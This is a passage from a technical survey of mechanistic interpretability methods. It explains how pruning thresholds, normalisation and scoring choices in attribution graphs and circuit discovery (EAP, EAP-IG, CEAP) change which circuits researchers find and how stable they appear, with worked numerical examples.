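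$$n_s = \sum_k p_k B_{ks}$$

### The two cuts

With these scores, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the nodes by influence and go down the ranking, keeping nodes while the running total is at most the node threshold (as a share of all influence). The output nodes have no influence of their own because nothing comes after them, so an implementation has to keep them as an exception.
2. Delete the other nodes together with their edges. Normalise the weights again, so that the inputs to each surviving node add up to 1, and recalculate every node's influence.
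3. Score each remaining edge by multiplying its new normalised weight by the new influence of its target, $A'_{ts}\, n'_t$. If the target is an output node, use its probability instead of its influence.
4. Rank the edges by score and go down the ranking until the running total reaches the edge threshold. Keep every edge that scores at least as much as the last one, including ties.

By default, the node threshold is about 80% and the edge threshold about 98%. Together they typically reduce the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold, although the exact figures depend on prompt length. Pruning nodes probably removes most of the edges too. If edges were spread evenly, deleting nine out of ten nodes would remove about 99% of the edges, and the edge threshold would account for only the remaining fivefold reduction.

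Ameisen and colleagues picked their thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and they call the choice "arbitrary". Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adjusted the thresholds in *SCAN*, which uses attribution graphs to decide which features to change when editing a fact stored in a language model. They set the node and edge thresholds to 0.8 and 0.98 for two of their models, but to 0.9 and 0.99 for Llama 3.1 8B.

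The choice of pruning threshold greatly affects what the reader sees. For one prompt, in which the model completes an invented acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report the graph's size and completeness at four pruning thresholds. Completeness measures how fully the graph traces the inputs of important nodes to features, and both pruned nodes and error nodes lower it.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
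|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The node set at 0.9 is 2.5 times as large as the one at 0.8. All four sets come from the same ranking, so the smaller ones should lie inside the larger ones, which would make the Jaccard index between these two 0.40. The table shows no natural place to stop, because the completeness added by each extra node declines gradually.

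### A worked example

The effect of the second normalisation is easiest to see in a very small graph. Suppose the only output node, $y$, has a weight of 1 and receives 0.6 of its input from feature $a$, 0.3 from $b$ and 0.1 from $c$. Two earlier features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, feed these three. All of $a$'s input comes from $x_1$, all of $c$'s from $x_2$, and $b$ receives 0.6 of its input from $x_1$ and 0.4 from $x_2$.

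| Node | Influence on $y$ | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 | 39% | 39% |
| $a$ | 0.60 | 30% | 69% |
| $b$ | 0.30 | 15% | 84% |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.22 | 11% | 95% |
| $c$ | 0.10 | 5% | 100% |

The influences add up to 2 because the algorithm counts each path twice, once for the early feature and once for the feature in the middle. The nodes that survive a node threshold of 80% can therefore supply less than 80% of the output. In this graph, the threshold would keep only $x_1$ and $a$, and $a$ supplies 60% of the input to $y$.

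A node threshold of 0.90 keeps $x_1$, $a$ and $b$. A looser threshold of 0.96 also keeps $x_2$. Both thresholds remove $c$, so $a$ then accounts for two thirds of the input to $y$ and $b$ for one third. The next table shows the edge scores after the second normalisation and which edges an edge threshold of 0.80 keeps.

| Edge | Node threshold 0.90 | Node threshold 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| $a \to y$ | 0.67, kept | 0.67, kept |
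| $x_1 \to a$ | 0.67, kept | 0.67, kept |
| $b \to y$ | 0.33, kept | 0.33, kept |
| $x_1 \to b$ | 0.33, kept | 0.20, dropped |
| $x_2 \to b$ | not in the graph | 0.13, dropped |

The tighter node threshold keeps the edge from $x_1$ to $b$, and the looser one drops it. Under both thresholds, $b$ has an influence of one third, which the algorithm divides among $b$'s inputs. The looser threshold keeps $x_2$ in the graph, so $x_1$ gets only 60% of that influence. The tighter threshold removes $x_2$, so $x_1$ gets all of it, including the credit for $x_2$'s contribution. The model and the raw edge weights are the same in both columns.

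Rescoring causes the entire difference here. If the algorithm had kept the edge scores from the full graph, $x_1 \to b$ would have scored 0.18 under both node thresholds, and the algorithm would have dropped it in both cases. The looser setting also keeps $x_2$ as a node but removes its only edge, and it keeps $b$ without showing where $b$'s activation comes from.

A configuration is one complete choice of thresholds, and a view is the set of edges it keeps. The example shows that a tighter node threshold can produce a view that isn't contained in the looser one. This result relies on $b \to y$ and $x_1 \to b$ having the same score in the first column, but it no longer depends on that tie if $b$ receives 0.4 from $x_1$ and 0.6 from $x_2$, and the edge threshold is raised to 0.90. The two node thresholds still select the same nodes as before, but now only the tighter view contains $x_1 \to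 b$ and only the looser view contains $x_2 \to b$. The views share three of the five edges in their union, so their Jaccard index is 0.6.

When only the edge threshold changes, the views are nested. A looser threshold keeps every edge that a tighter one keeps, because the edge ranking stays the same. Nesting isn't guaranteed when the node threshold changes, so anyone counting how many configurations an edge survives in can't assume that an edge found at a tight setting will also appear at every looser one.

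The result also depends on whether a rule keeps the item that takes the cumulative influence across the threshold. A rule that keeps it would retain $x_2$ at 0.90 in the original example, giving the same view as Ameisen and colleagues' rule at 0.96. *DifFRACT* uses this kind of rule for its nodes. The documentation of an open-source library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, also describes a cutoff that the cumulative influence has to reach. Anyone comparing two published graphs therefore needs to know both the rule and the threshold used for each.

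### What absolute values hide

The algorithm takes absolute values at the start, so a node's influence measures how strongly it is connected to the output, but not whether it raises or lowers the output. Suppose a feature $x$ is the only input to two others, $p$ and $q$, and that $p$ raises the output score by 2 while $q$ lowers it by 2. After normalisation, $p$ and $q$ each have an influence of 0.5 and $x$ has an influence of 1, so $x$ ranks first. But if switching off $x$ also switched off $p$ and $q$, the output score would stay the same.

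Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero before normalising. In the example, $q$ would then lose all its influence and the graph would show $x$ purely as a cause of the output.

Liu and colleagues keep the signs when they add up the strengths of all paths. Opposing paths can then cancel, so $x$ would score zero and be pruned, even though it drives both features that act on the output. Their published algorithm also ranks each node's sources from the highest signed score to the lowest. Taken literally, this puts the strongest inhibitors last and cuts them first, although their example graph still contains some suppressing edges.

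No single score can capture both a node's net effect and the amount of opposing activity behind it. Pruning by absolute values seems safer, provided the analyst then checks the signs of the raw weights, because it keeps opposing influences in the graph. In the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt, for instance, basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

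Cancellation can also occur before pruning starts. *DifFRACT* merges all occurrences of a feature across positions into one node and sums their signed contributions. A feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another therefore gets a small edge, which pruning may then remove. The paper reports that this did not seem to be the main limitation for the targets it examined.

By default, attribution graphs contain only active features, so a feature that others have suppressed completely has no node, and the graph doesn't show what inhibited it. Ameisen and colleagues found an example in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made up an answer, an analyst would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph leaves them out.

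Loosening the thresholds doesn't help, because pruning can only keep or remove nodes already in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues instead compared prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features active for at least one of the two prompts.

### Why the same threshold gives graphs of different sizes

A cumulative threshold fixes a share of the influence, so the number of nodes needed to reach it depends on how evenly the influence is spread. In a graph of ten nodes with a threshold of 80%, one node is enough if it has 82% of the influence, but eight are needed if all ten have equal influence.

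*DifFRACT* provides a real example. It builds attribution graphs for FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator that processes image patches and prompt tokens in two separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step. The paper used the same thresholds of 80% and 98% for 51 graphs with an image feature as the target and 35 with a text feature. The table gives the medians. The "before" figures were taken after positions were merged.

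| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes before pruning | 900 | 1,010 |
| Nodes after pruning | 310 | 493 |
| Edges before pruning | 272,805 | 421,750 |
| Edges after pruning | 16,297 | 61,240 |

Pruning kept about a third of the nodes and 6% of the edges for image targets, and about half of the nodes and 15% of the edges for text targets. The paper's explanation is that a few image features hold much of the influence in their stream, while influence in the text stream is more evenly spread. This is plausible, but the figures don't isolate the cause, because each graph contains features from both streams. The results also varied a lot within each group. At identical settings, the pruned graphs for image targets had between 8,436 and 65,259 edges.

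One pruned graph can therefore be larger than another even if the analyst did not use a looser threshold for it. Keeping a fixed number of nodes would make the graphs the same size, but they would then retain different shares of the influence.

The threshold is also a share of what the graph contained before pruning, which depends on earlier limits. Calculating every edge takes a lot of compute, so *DifFRACT* starts from the target and works backwards, calculating the inputs of the most influential features first. It stops after 1,000 features and groups the contributions of the others into error nodes. In a test on 30 targets with the same pruning thresholds, the pruned graphs had an average of 317 nodes with a limit of 500 features and 652 with a limit of 1,500. The rank correlation between the graph's predictions and the effects of switching features off rose only slightly, from 0.66 to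 0.69. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar procedure for long prompts, so the same issue may arise there.

A graph pruned at a threshold of 80% does not necessarily explain 80% of its target. *DifFRACT* ranks only features and inputs, and it keeps every error node regardless of influence. In the pruned graphs for text targets, features supplied on average 84% of the quantity being explained. For image targets, features supplied 46% and error nodes another 30%.

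The paper also checks how closely the direct contributions in each graph add up to the target's actual value. Pruning raised the average discrepancy from 7.9% to 12.4% for image targets and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text targets. These increases are modest for such a large reduction in size, but omitted positive and negative contributions can cancel each other out. On some targets the discrepancy fell after pruning, which the paper treats as an artifact of the measure and not as a sign of a better explanation.

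### One threshold for the whole graph or one per layer

An analyst also has to decide which items to rank together. Ameisen and colleagues rank all the nodes in one list, then all the edges in another. If scores are much larger in one part of the model than in another, pruning from a single list can remove nearly everything from the part with lower scores.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer two rules for pruning edges. They study why a language model chose a wrong token over a correct one, using graphs whose nodes are the model's internal states at each layer and token position. The global rule applies one absolute threshold to every edge, and they recommend it when scores have a similar scale across layers. The per-layer rule applies a cumulative threshold separately to each pair of connected layers, so it keeps the same share of the total score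 in each pair even if the scales differ.

In an invented example, three edges between layers 1 and 2 have scores of 10, 6 and 4, and three edges between layers 2 and 3 have scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Rule | Layers 1 to 2 | Layers 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global threshold of 2 | 10, 6, 4 | none |
| Per-layer threshold of 75% | 10, 6 | 1, 0.6 |

The global threshold keeps more of the total score (20 out of 22, compared with 17.6) but breaks every path from layer 1 to layer 3. After pruning, Tan and colleagues run a clean-up step that discards every node that no longer has a path to the final prediction. If layer 3 held the prediction, this step would also discard the three edges that the global threshold had kept.

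The per-layer rule avoids this problem, but it preserves three quarters of the total for each pair of layers, even if a pair contributes almost nothing to the answer. The edges it keeps for that pair may then be mostly noise.

*DifFRACT* makes a similar choice, applying the 80% and 98% thresholds separately to its image and text streams. Image features dominate the later layers and text features are concentrated in the early ones, so a single threshold could remove whole regions of one stream that take part in the computation. Thresholding the streams separately protects the weaker one, but it also means that both streams appear in a pruned graph partly because of the pruning rule.

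Liu and colleagues also apply a cumulative threshold to each node's inputs. Their pseudocode discards the edge that brings the running total up to the threshold, along with all the edges after it. In the worked example, $a$ would lose its only input, because $x_1$ accounts for 100% of the total and so reaches any threshold immediately. This is less likely with real features, which usually have many inputs, but a feature with one dominant input could still lose that input.

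### Testing influence by switching features off

All these rules depend on influence being a good guide to what matters in the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did, which supports counting indirect paths. Both predicted the change better than the feature's activation did.

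In a second test, on pairs of features, the Spearman rank correlation between the influence implied by the graph and the size of the measured effect averaged 0.72. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

The test conditions were fairly favourable to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed, as they do when building it. They point out that experiments under these conditions are almost bound to confirm the direct edges, so the informative part is whether the graph predicts effects that pass through other features. They applied each change over a window of three layers, a choice they again describe as arbitrary.

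Other measurements suggest that long paths are less reliable than short ones. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Influence is summed over paths of every length, so it includes some of these less reliable paths.

*DifFRACT* ran a comparable test on its 86 graphs. For each graph, it took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, switched off each one in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. The mean Spearman correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets, and individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The Pearson correlations were higher, at 0.77 and 0.74, because they depend mostly on the few pairs with a large influence,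 where the predictions were good. At low and intermediate levels, pairs with similar predicted influence could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. If the same pattern holds near a pruning cutoff, which has to separate items with similar scores, the choice of which ones to keep will often be unreliable.

These results support ranking nodes by influence, but not any particular threshold. A Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, while the nodes kept by a cumulative threshold also depend on the sizes of the scores. Squaring every influence in the worked example would leave the ranking and any Spearman correlation unchanged. But the running totals would become 54%, 87%, 95%, 99% and 100%, and a node threshold of 0.90 would keep two nodes instead of three. A correlation of 0.72 would be compatible with either selection.

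The experiments also switch off one feature at a time, but pruning typically discards about 90% of the nodes together. Many small effects can add up, and one discarded feature may have been a backup for another. Completeness doesn't measure this combined effect either, because it is calculated from the graph's weights without rerunning the model. To compare thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, researchers would have to disable everything each graph leaves out and measure how well the model still produces its answer, which is how they usually test task circuits.

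## How much task circuits change with the analyst's settings

An attribution graph explains one prompt. To find a task circuit, an analyst must also choose a set of prompts, a way to combine scores across them, and replacement values for the activations outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues varied these choices for circuits found with EAP and related methods. The circuits often changed a great deal, although their small size accounts for part of the measured change.

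### Resampling and rewording the prompts

The study covers GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, a base model and one fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its three tasks are subject–verb agreement, indirect object identification (IOI) and Greater-Than. In IOI, the model reads that two people went somewhere, then completes a sentence about one of them giving something to the other. It should supply the recipient's name. In Greater-Than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32.

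To select a circuit, Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores. If these don't contain a path from input to output, they add edges, up to 2,000, until a path appears. They measure how similar the circuits' structures are with the Jaccard index, averaged over all pairs of circuits. They also measure circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone makes a different prediction from the full model.

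They changed the prompts in three ways: by resampling the original dataset with replacement (the bootstrap), by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

These averages don't cover the same cases. Subject–verb agreement had no paraphrases, and on that task the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. Over the five model–task combinations that appear in all three rows, the mean Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, and the mean errors are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15. On this fairer comparison, paraphrases and new datasets give similar errors, and the bootstrap looks even worse.

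For the base Llama model on IOI, the Jaccard index was 0.39 with bootstrap resamples and 0.86 with new datasets, and the error fell from 0.66 to 0.15. This is odd because two resamples of one dataset should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Resampling alone can't easily explain such a large fall in error. Méloux and colleagues took their original prompts from earlier research and had a generator for making more, so the two kinds of dataset may also have differed in content.

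GPT-2's circuits were more stable than Llama's. On IOI, for example, GPT-2's Jaccard index under the bootstrap was 0.67. Its score of 1.00 on subject–verb agreement is less impressive, because its circuit for that task was a single edge under most settings.

### Seven configurations of one model

Méloux and colleagues next kept the prompts fixed and changed the method. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Llama model on Greater-Than. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the clean and corrupted inputs, and another between activations inside the network. The simplest method uses only the two endpoints. "Replacement" is the value substituted for a removed activation, which can be its value on the corrupted prompt, its mean, or its mean at each token position. The median circuit, in the fourth row, has 28 edges. The number of shared edges is calculated from the circuit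 sizes and the Jaccard indices.

| Scoring | Combined by | Replacement | Error | Edges | Jaccard with median circuit | Edges shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | sum | corrupted | 0.20 | 23 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, activations | sum | corrupted | 0.20 | 17 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | median | corrupted | 0.20 | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean | 0.19 | 28 | 1.000 | 28 |
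| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | mean by position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.298 | 14 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | sum | corrupted | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 | 16 |
| Endpoints only | sum | corrupted | 0.20 | 16 | 0.419 | 13 |

The lowest Jaccard index, 0.086, reflects a real disagreement, since seven of that circuit's ten edges are missing from the median circuit. The value of 0.571 reflects only a difference in size, since all 16 edges of that circuit are in the larger median circuit. The difference in size is more extreme for the base Llama model on IOI, where one configuration produced a circuit of 448 edges that contains all seven edges of the median circuit, giving an index of 0.016.

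*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the same pattern across random seeds. For IOI, a median of 93% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger one, but the median Jaccard index was only 0.53. Reporting both measures would show whether two circuits conflict or merely differ in size.

When circuits are small, a single edge can also change the index substantially. Across the three tasks, the instruction-tuned model's circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. On IOI, the three-edge circuit found by EAP shares two edges with the six-edge median circuit, which gives an index of 0.286. If the third edge had also matched, the index would have been 0.5.

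The error seems to depend more on the replacement values than on which edges are in the circuit. With corrupted activations, all five circuits had an error of 0.20 on Greater-Than and 0.69 on IOI, and the five for subject–verb agreement had errors of 0.75 or 0.76. On IOI, two configurations found the same six edges, yet the error was 0.69 with corrupted activations and 0.82 with positional means. Circuits this small may carry so little of the input that the replacement values largely determine the output. Running an empty circuit would test this explanation. If it had the same error, the similar errors in the table, most of which are close to 0.20, would not be evidence that quite different circuits work equally well.

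### How selection amplifies small differences

A small change in scores can produce a large change in the circuit, because each edge is either kept or dropped based on its score. Suppose edges A and B have true average effects of 0.101 and 0.099, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005, B will score higher than A in about 39% of samples. Two analysts with separate samples would pick different edges nearly half the time, even though the effects differ by only 2%. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard deviation, but B still scores higher in 29% of samples.

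Swapping one edge for another lowers the Jaccard index more in a small circuit than in a large one. In a three-edge circuit, if the other two edges stay the same, the swap lowers the index from 1 to 0.5. In a 100-edge circuit, if the other 99 stay the same, the index only falls to 0.98. However, a larger circuit will usually have more edges with nearly tied scores around the cutoff, so several may change at once.

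Requiring a circuit to be connected can amplify the noise further. If B is the only link between a group of edges and the output, dropping B disconnects the whole group, so the selection procedure discards it too.

More data should help when circuits vary because of sampling noise. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits from repeated runs became steadily more similar as the number of images grew. Analysts can also use bootstrap resamples to filter out edges with unreliable scores.

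Sampling noise has two sources, which Méloux and colleagues separated by measuring exact patching effects on individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The first is the model itself. An edge's exact effect varied widely between prompts, so any average depends on which prompts are in the sample. The second is EAP's approximation. On IOI, EAP scores generally had a lower mean and standard deviation than the exact effects, but their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean) was consistently higher. This relative spread matters here because the selection depends on the ranking.

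Exact patching would remove the second source but not the first. More prompts would make the average effect more precise, but if an edge matters on only half the prompts, its average would still describe neither half.

### A scoring method that reduces resampling variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the prompts are a new sample from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is the variation in a circuit's faithfulness across individual prompts, where scores can differ widely even if the circuit is faithful on average.

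Their remedy for the first kind is CEAP, a version of EAP based on a quantity called conductance. By averaging the gradient evenly along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one, EAP-IG treats each activation as if it moved at a constant rate. CEAP divides the path into steps and multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

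Here $M$ is the task metric, $a$ is one component of the activation on an edge, and $x^0, \ldots, x^K$ are evenly spaced points between the two inputs.

In an invented example with two steps, one edge's activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 0, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 2. The edge actually contributes 0.2, and CEAP gives it that score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1 and scores it 1. A second edge's activation rises evenly from 0 to 1 with a constant gradient of 0.5, and both methods correctly score it 0.5. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge above the second, although patching the second would change the output more.

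Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks edges correctly, while EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly. Real networks also combine signals in other ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee that conductance ranks edges correctly in a language model.

They compared the two methods on four GPT-2 and Pythia models (the Pythia models have 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters), using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each task they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and calculated the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this at a range of circuit sizes and kept different sentence templates separate. Comparing circuits with the same target size largely avoids the low overlap that arises when a small circuit is nested inside a much larger one.

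CEAP's circuits were more repeatable than EAP-IG's or about equally so, as measured by the Jaccard index, but they were not consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all the subject–verb agreement templates, but the results for the other two tasks were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest that faithfulness did not consistently improve because both methods score edges along a path on which the whole model is intact, while the faithfulness test replaces the activations on every excluded edge, which changes the path.

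### Different templates can use different circuits

CEAP does not remove the variance due to wording. To study it, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also found template-dependent circuits on the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for IOI in GPT-2 small, between prompts that mention the two names in the order ABBA and those that use BABA. Circuits in Gemma, a more recent model, did not divide as neatly by template.

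Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.80 for paraphrases, which seems to conflict with this, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If two datasets contain a similar mix of templates, their average circuits can be nearly identical even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows that circuits with different edges can do the same job, so low overlap does not prove that the model works differently on two prompts. Wu and colleagues give one example in which the circuits also functioned differently. Both prompts call for a plural verb, one beginning "The senators like to watch" and the other "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.13. On the teachers prompt, the full model favoured plural verbs by 0.12 in probability, but the senators circuit favoured singular verbs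 by 0.22. The teachers circuit did much better on the senators prompt, where it favoured plural verbs by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. Their experiments support a more modest claim, that a circuit found on some templates may fail on others. A researcher can test this by holding back some templates and checking the circuit on them.

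They also checked whether sparse models, trained with most of their weights at zero, use one circuit for all templates. The models write computer code, and one task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The average Jaccard index between circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in the dense model closest to it in performance. Making the models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but it raised the overlap between different tasks by a comparable amount, so the circuits may simply have shared more general-purpose parts.

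### Faithfulness scores have settings too

The value that replaces a removed activation affects a circuit's measured quality as well as which edges it includes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrate this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They list six choices involved in any test of a circuit's quality, including whether to replace nodes or edges, which values to substitute, and whether to do so at every token position. Of seven earlier studies, no two made all six choices the same way.

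One of these studies identified an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by hand and reported a faithfulness of 87%. This score measures how much of the full model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one the circuit preserves. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. When they also limited the replacements to the token positions that the circuit specified, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's preference for the correct name was stronger than the full model's. Replacing activations at every position gave lower scores, as did using values from a corrupted prompt instead of mean activations, although the latter difference was not statistically significant for edges.

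In a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, these choices can also determine which circuit is correct. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the transformer carries only information about token positions. Setting its activation to zero destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so by that test the edge is unnecessary. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to find the circuit as to define the correct one, all three algorithms they tried recovered it perfectly.

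Two configurations that use different replacements may measure different things, and both may be right. An analyst who keeps only the edges their circuits share would discard the edge for token positions as noise, even though it is essential under one of the configurations.

Faithfulness also varied between prompts. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread for the IOI circuit, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the circuit failed to match the model on many individual prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless. They start with Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness ratio, the circuit's effect divided by the full model's, and measure unfaithfulness as its distance from 1. When the model's effect is small, even a small gap between the two effects can produce a large score. If the effect is 0.5 in the model and 0.4 in the circuit, unfaithfulness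 is 0.2. If the effect is 0.01 in the model and 0.11 in the circuit, the gap is still 0.1, but unfaithfulness is 10.

In their experiments, extreme values usually occurred on prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero. This happened even when they found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging scores over prompts was not the main cause. They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, which gives such prompts less weight. That deals with the outliers, but failures in opposite directions can cancel out in the sum, so the gap on individual prompts is still worth reporting.

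### Experiments that change the cutoff

Few of these results show what happens when an analyst changes only the cutoff. Méloux and colleagues used the same selection procedure throughout the table of seven configurations, so the other settings determined the circuits' sizes. In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, they varied the pruning strategy together with the resampling, the scoring method, the way of combining scores and the replacement. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. It is impossible to isolate the effect of the pruning strategy from these figures. Miller and colleagues mainly varied how they evaluated existing circuits.

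*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven settings for finding IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, including the threshold, the scoring method, the replacement, the evaluation metric and the sample of prompts. About half of the 15,840 configurations that ran produced no circuit that met the threshold rule. Among the remaining 7,561, the median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04.

Much of this disagreement comes from the circuits' sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of the pairs differed in size by a factor of 25 or more. The Jaccard index of such a pair can't exceed 0.04, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller one.

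Mahale also summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Two configurations gave different statements 73% of the time. This fell to 71% when the threshold setting was held fixed, 59% when the evaluation metric was held fixed, and 27% when only circuits of the same size were compared. Fixing the threshold made little difference because the same threshold led to very different sizes under different metrics and replacements. Size doesn't explain all of the variation, since circuits of the same size still often differed in which layers they mainly occupied.

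Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, varied two cutoffs. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts by keeping the top $K$% of attention heads and MLPs. The task circuit contained the components that appeared in at least $P$% of these circuits. With EAP-IG scores and $K = 10$, the task circuit covered a median of 89% of a single prompt's circuit at $P = 50$. Raising $P$ reduced the mean coverage to 61% at $P = 85$ and 39% at $P = 100$. Raising $K$ to 30 increased the median coverage at $P = 50$ to 98%, though larger selections also overlap more by chance.

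For individual neurons, coverage was only 4% at $K = 10$ and $P = 50$, so the level of detail mattered far more than either cutoff. The scoring method also mattered a great deal. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back through the network. For heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less (average Jaccard index 0.23) than EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks (0.56).

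### Setting a minimum for stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over bootstrap resamples, justify their settings, and test alternatives. As a stress test, they also suggest replacing the usual corruption with noise added to the token embeddings, at an amplitude of about 0.2 for GPT-2 small. In their test, more noise generally made the circuits less similar and less accurate. Above an amplitude of 0.5, however, the circuits became more stable but performed poorly, so researchers need to report error alongside stability.

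Many of the paper's own circuits would miss a fixed minimum Jaccard index of, say, 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task with bootstrap results, only GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement, whose circuit has a single edge, reaches 0.8 under bootstrap. With new datasets, four of the eight reach it.

A fixed cutoff for the Jaccard index is also stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of equal size must share at least eight ninths of their edges to reach 0.8. Circuits with 900 edges each can therefore differ in 100 of them, but circuits with six edges each must be identical, because sharing five gives an index of 0.71.

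*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests whether circuits for grading text survive a rewording of the prompt, using reference points specific to each task instead of a fixed threshold. Circuits found from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–80%, which is a practical ceiling. Random edges overlapped by 0.7–5%, and circuits for different grading tasks by 24–49%. An overlap of 70% after rewording would therefore be about as high as the data allow, though it would miss a fixed threshold of 80%. An overlap of 40% would be far above chance, but no higher than the overlap between circuits for different tasks.

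## Selecting edges and scoring circuits across all sizes

After scoring every edge, an analyst has to choose a set of edges that connects the input to the output. The highest-scoring edges often don't connect the two on their own, and different ways of filling the gaps give different circuits from the same scores. The analyst also has to decide how large the circuit should be. One benchmark avoids that decision by testing circuits of many sizes and combining the results.

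### From a ranked list to a connected circuit

The simplest rule is top-k selection, which Hanna and colleagues call top-n. It may keep edges connected to nodes that have no incoming or no outgoing edges in the circuit. In the faithfulness test, a node with no incoming edges receives only corrupted input, as if it were outside the circuit, and a node with no outgoing edges can't affect the output. Hanna and colleagues delete both kinds of node, repeating until none remain, because deleting one node can leave another without incoming or outgoing edges.

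A greedy search produced more faithful circuits. It starts with only the output node. At each step, it considers the edges that lead into a node already in the circuit and adds the one with the highest absolute score, along with its source node. Every edge it adds has a path to the output but may not have one from the input. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges had nothing left after the clean-up, and a circuit of 1,000 edges had 807 left. EAP had given too low a score to an essential edge, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP.

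Searching forwards from the input would reverse the problem. *MINAR* (2026) avoids it by building circuits from complete paths between input and output, although a path that includes a strong edge may also include weak ones.

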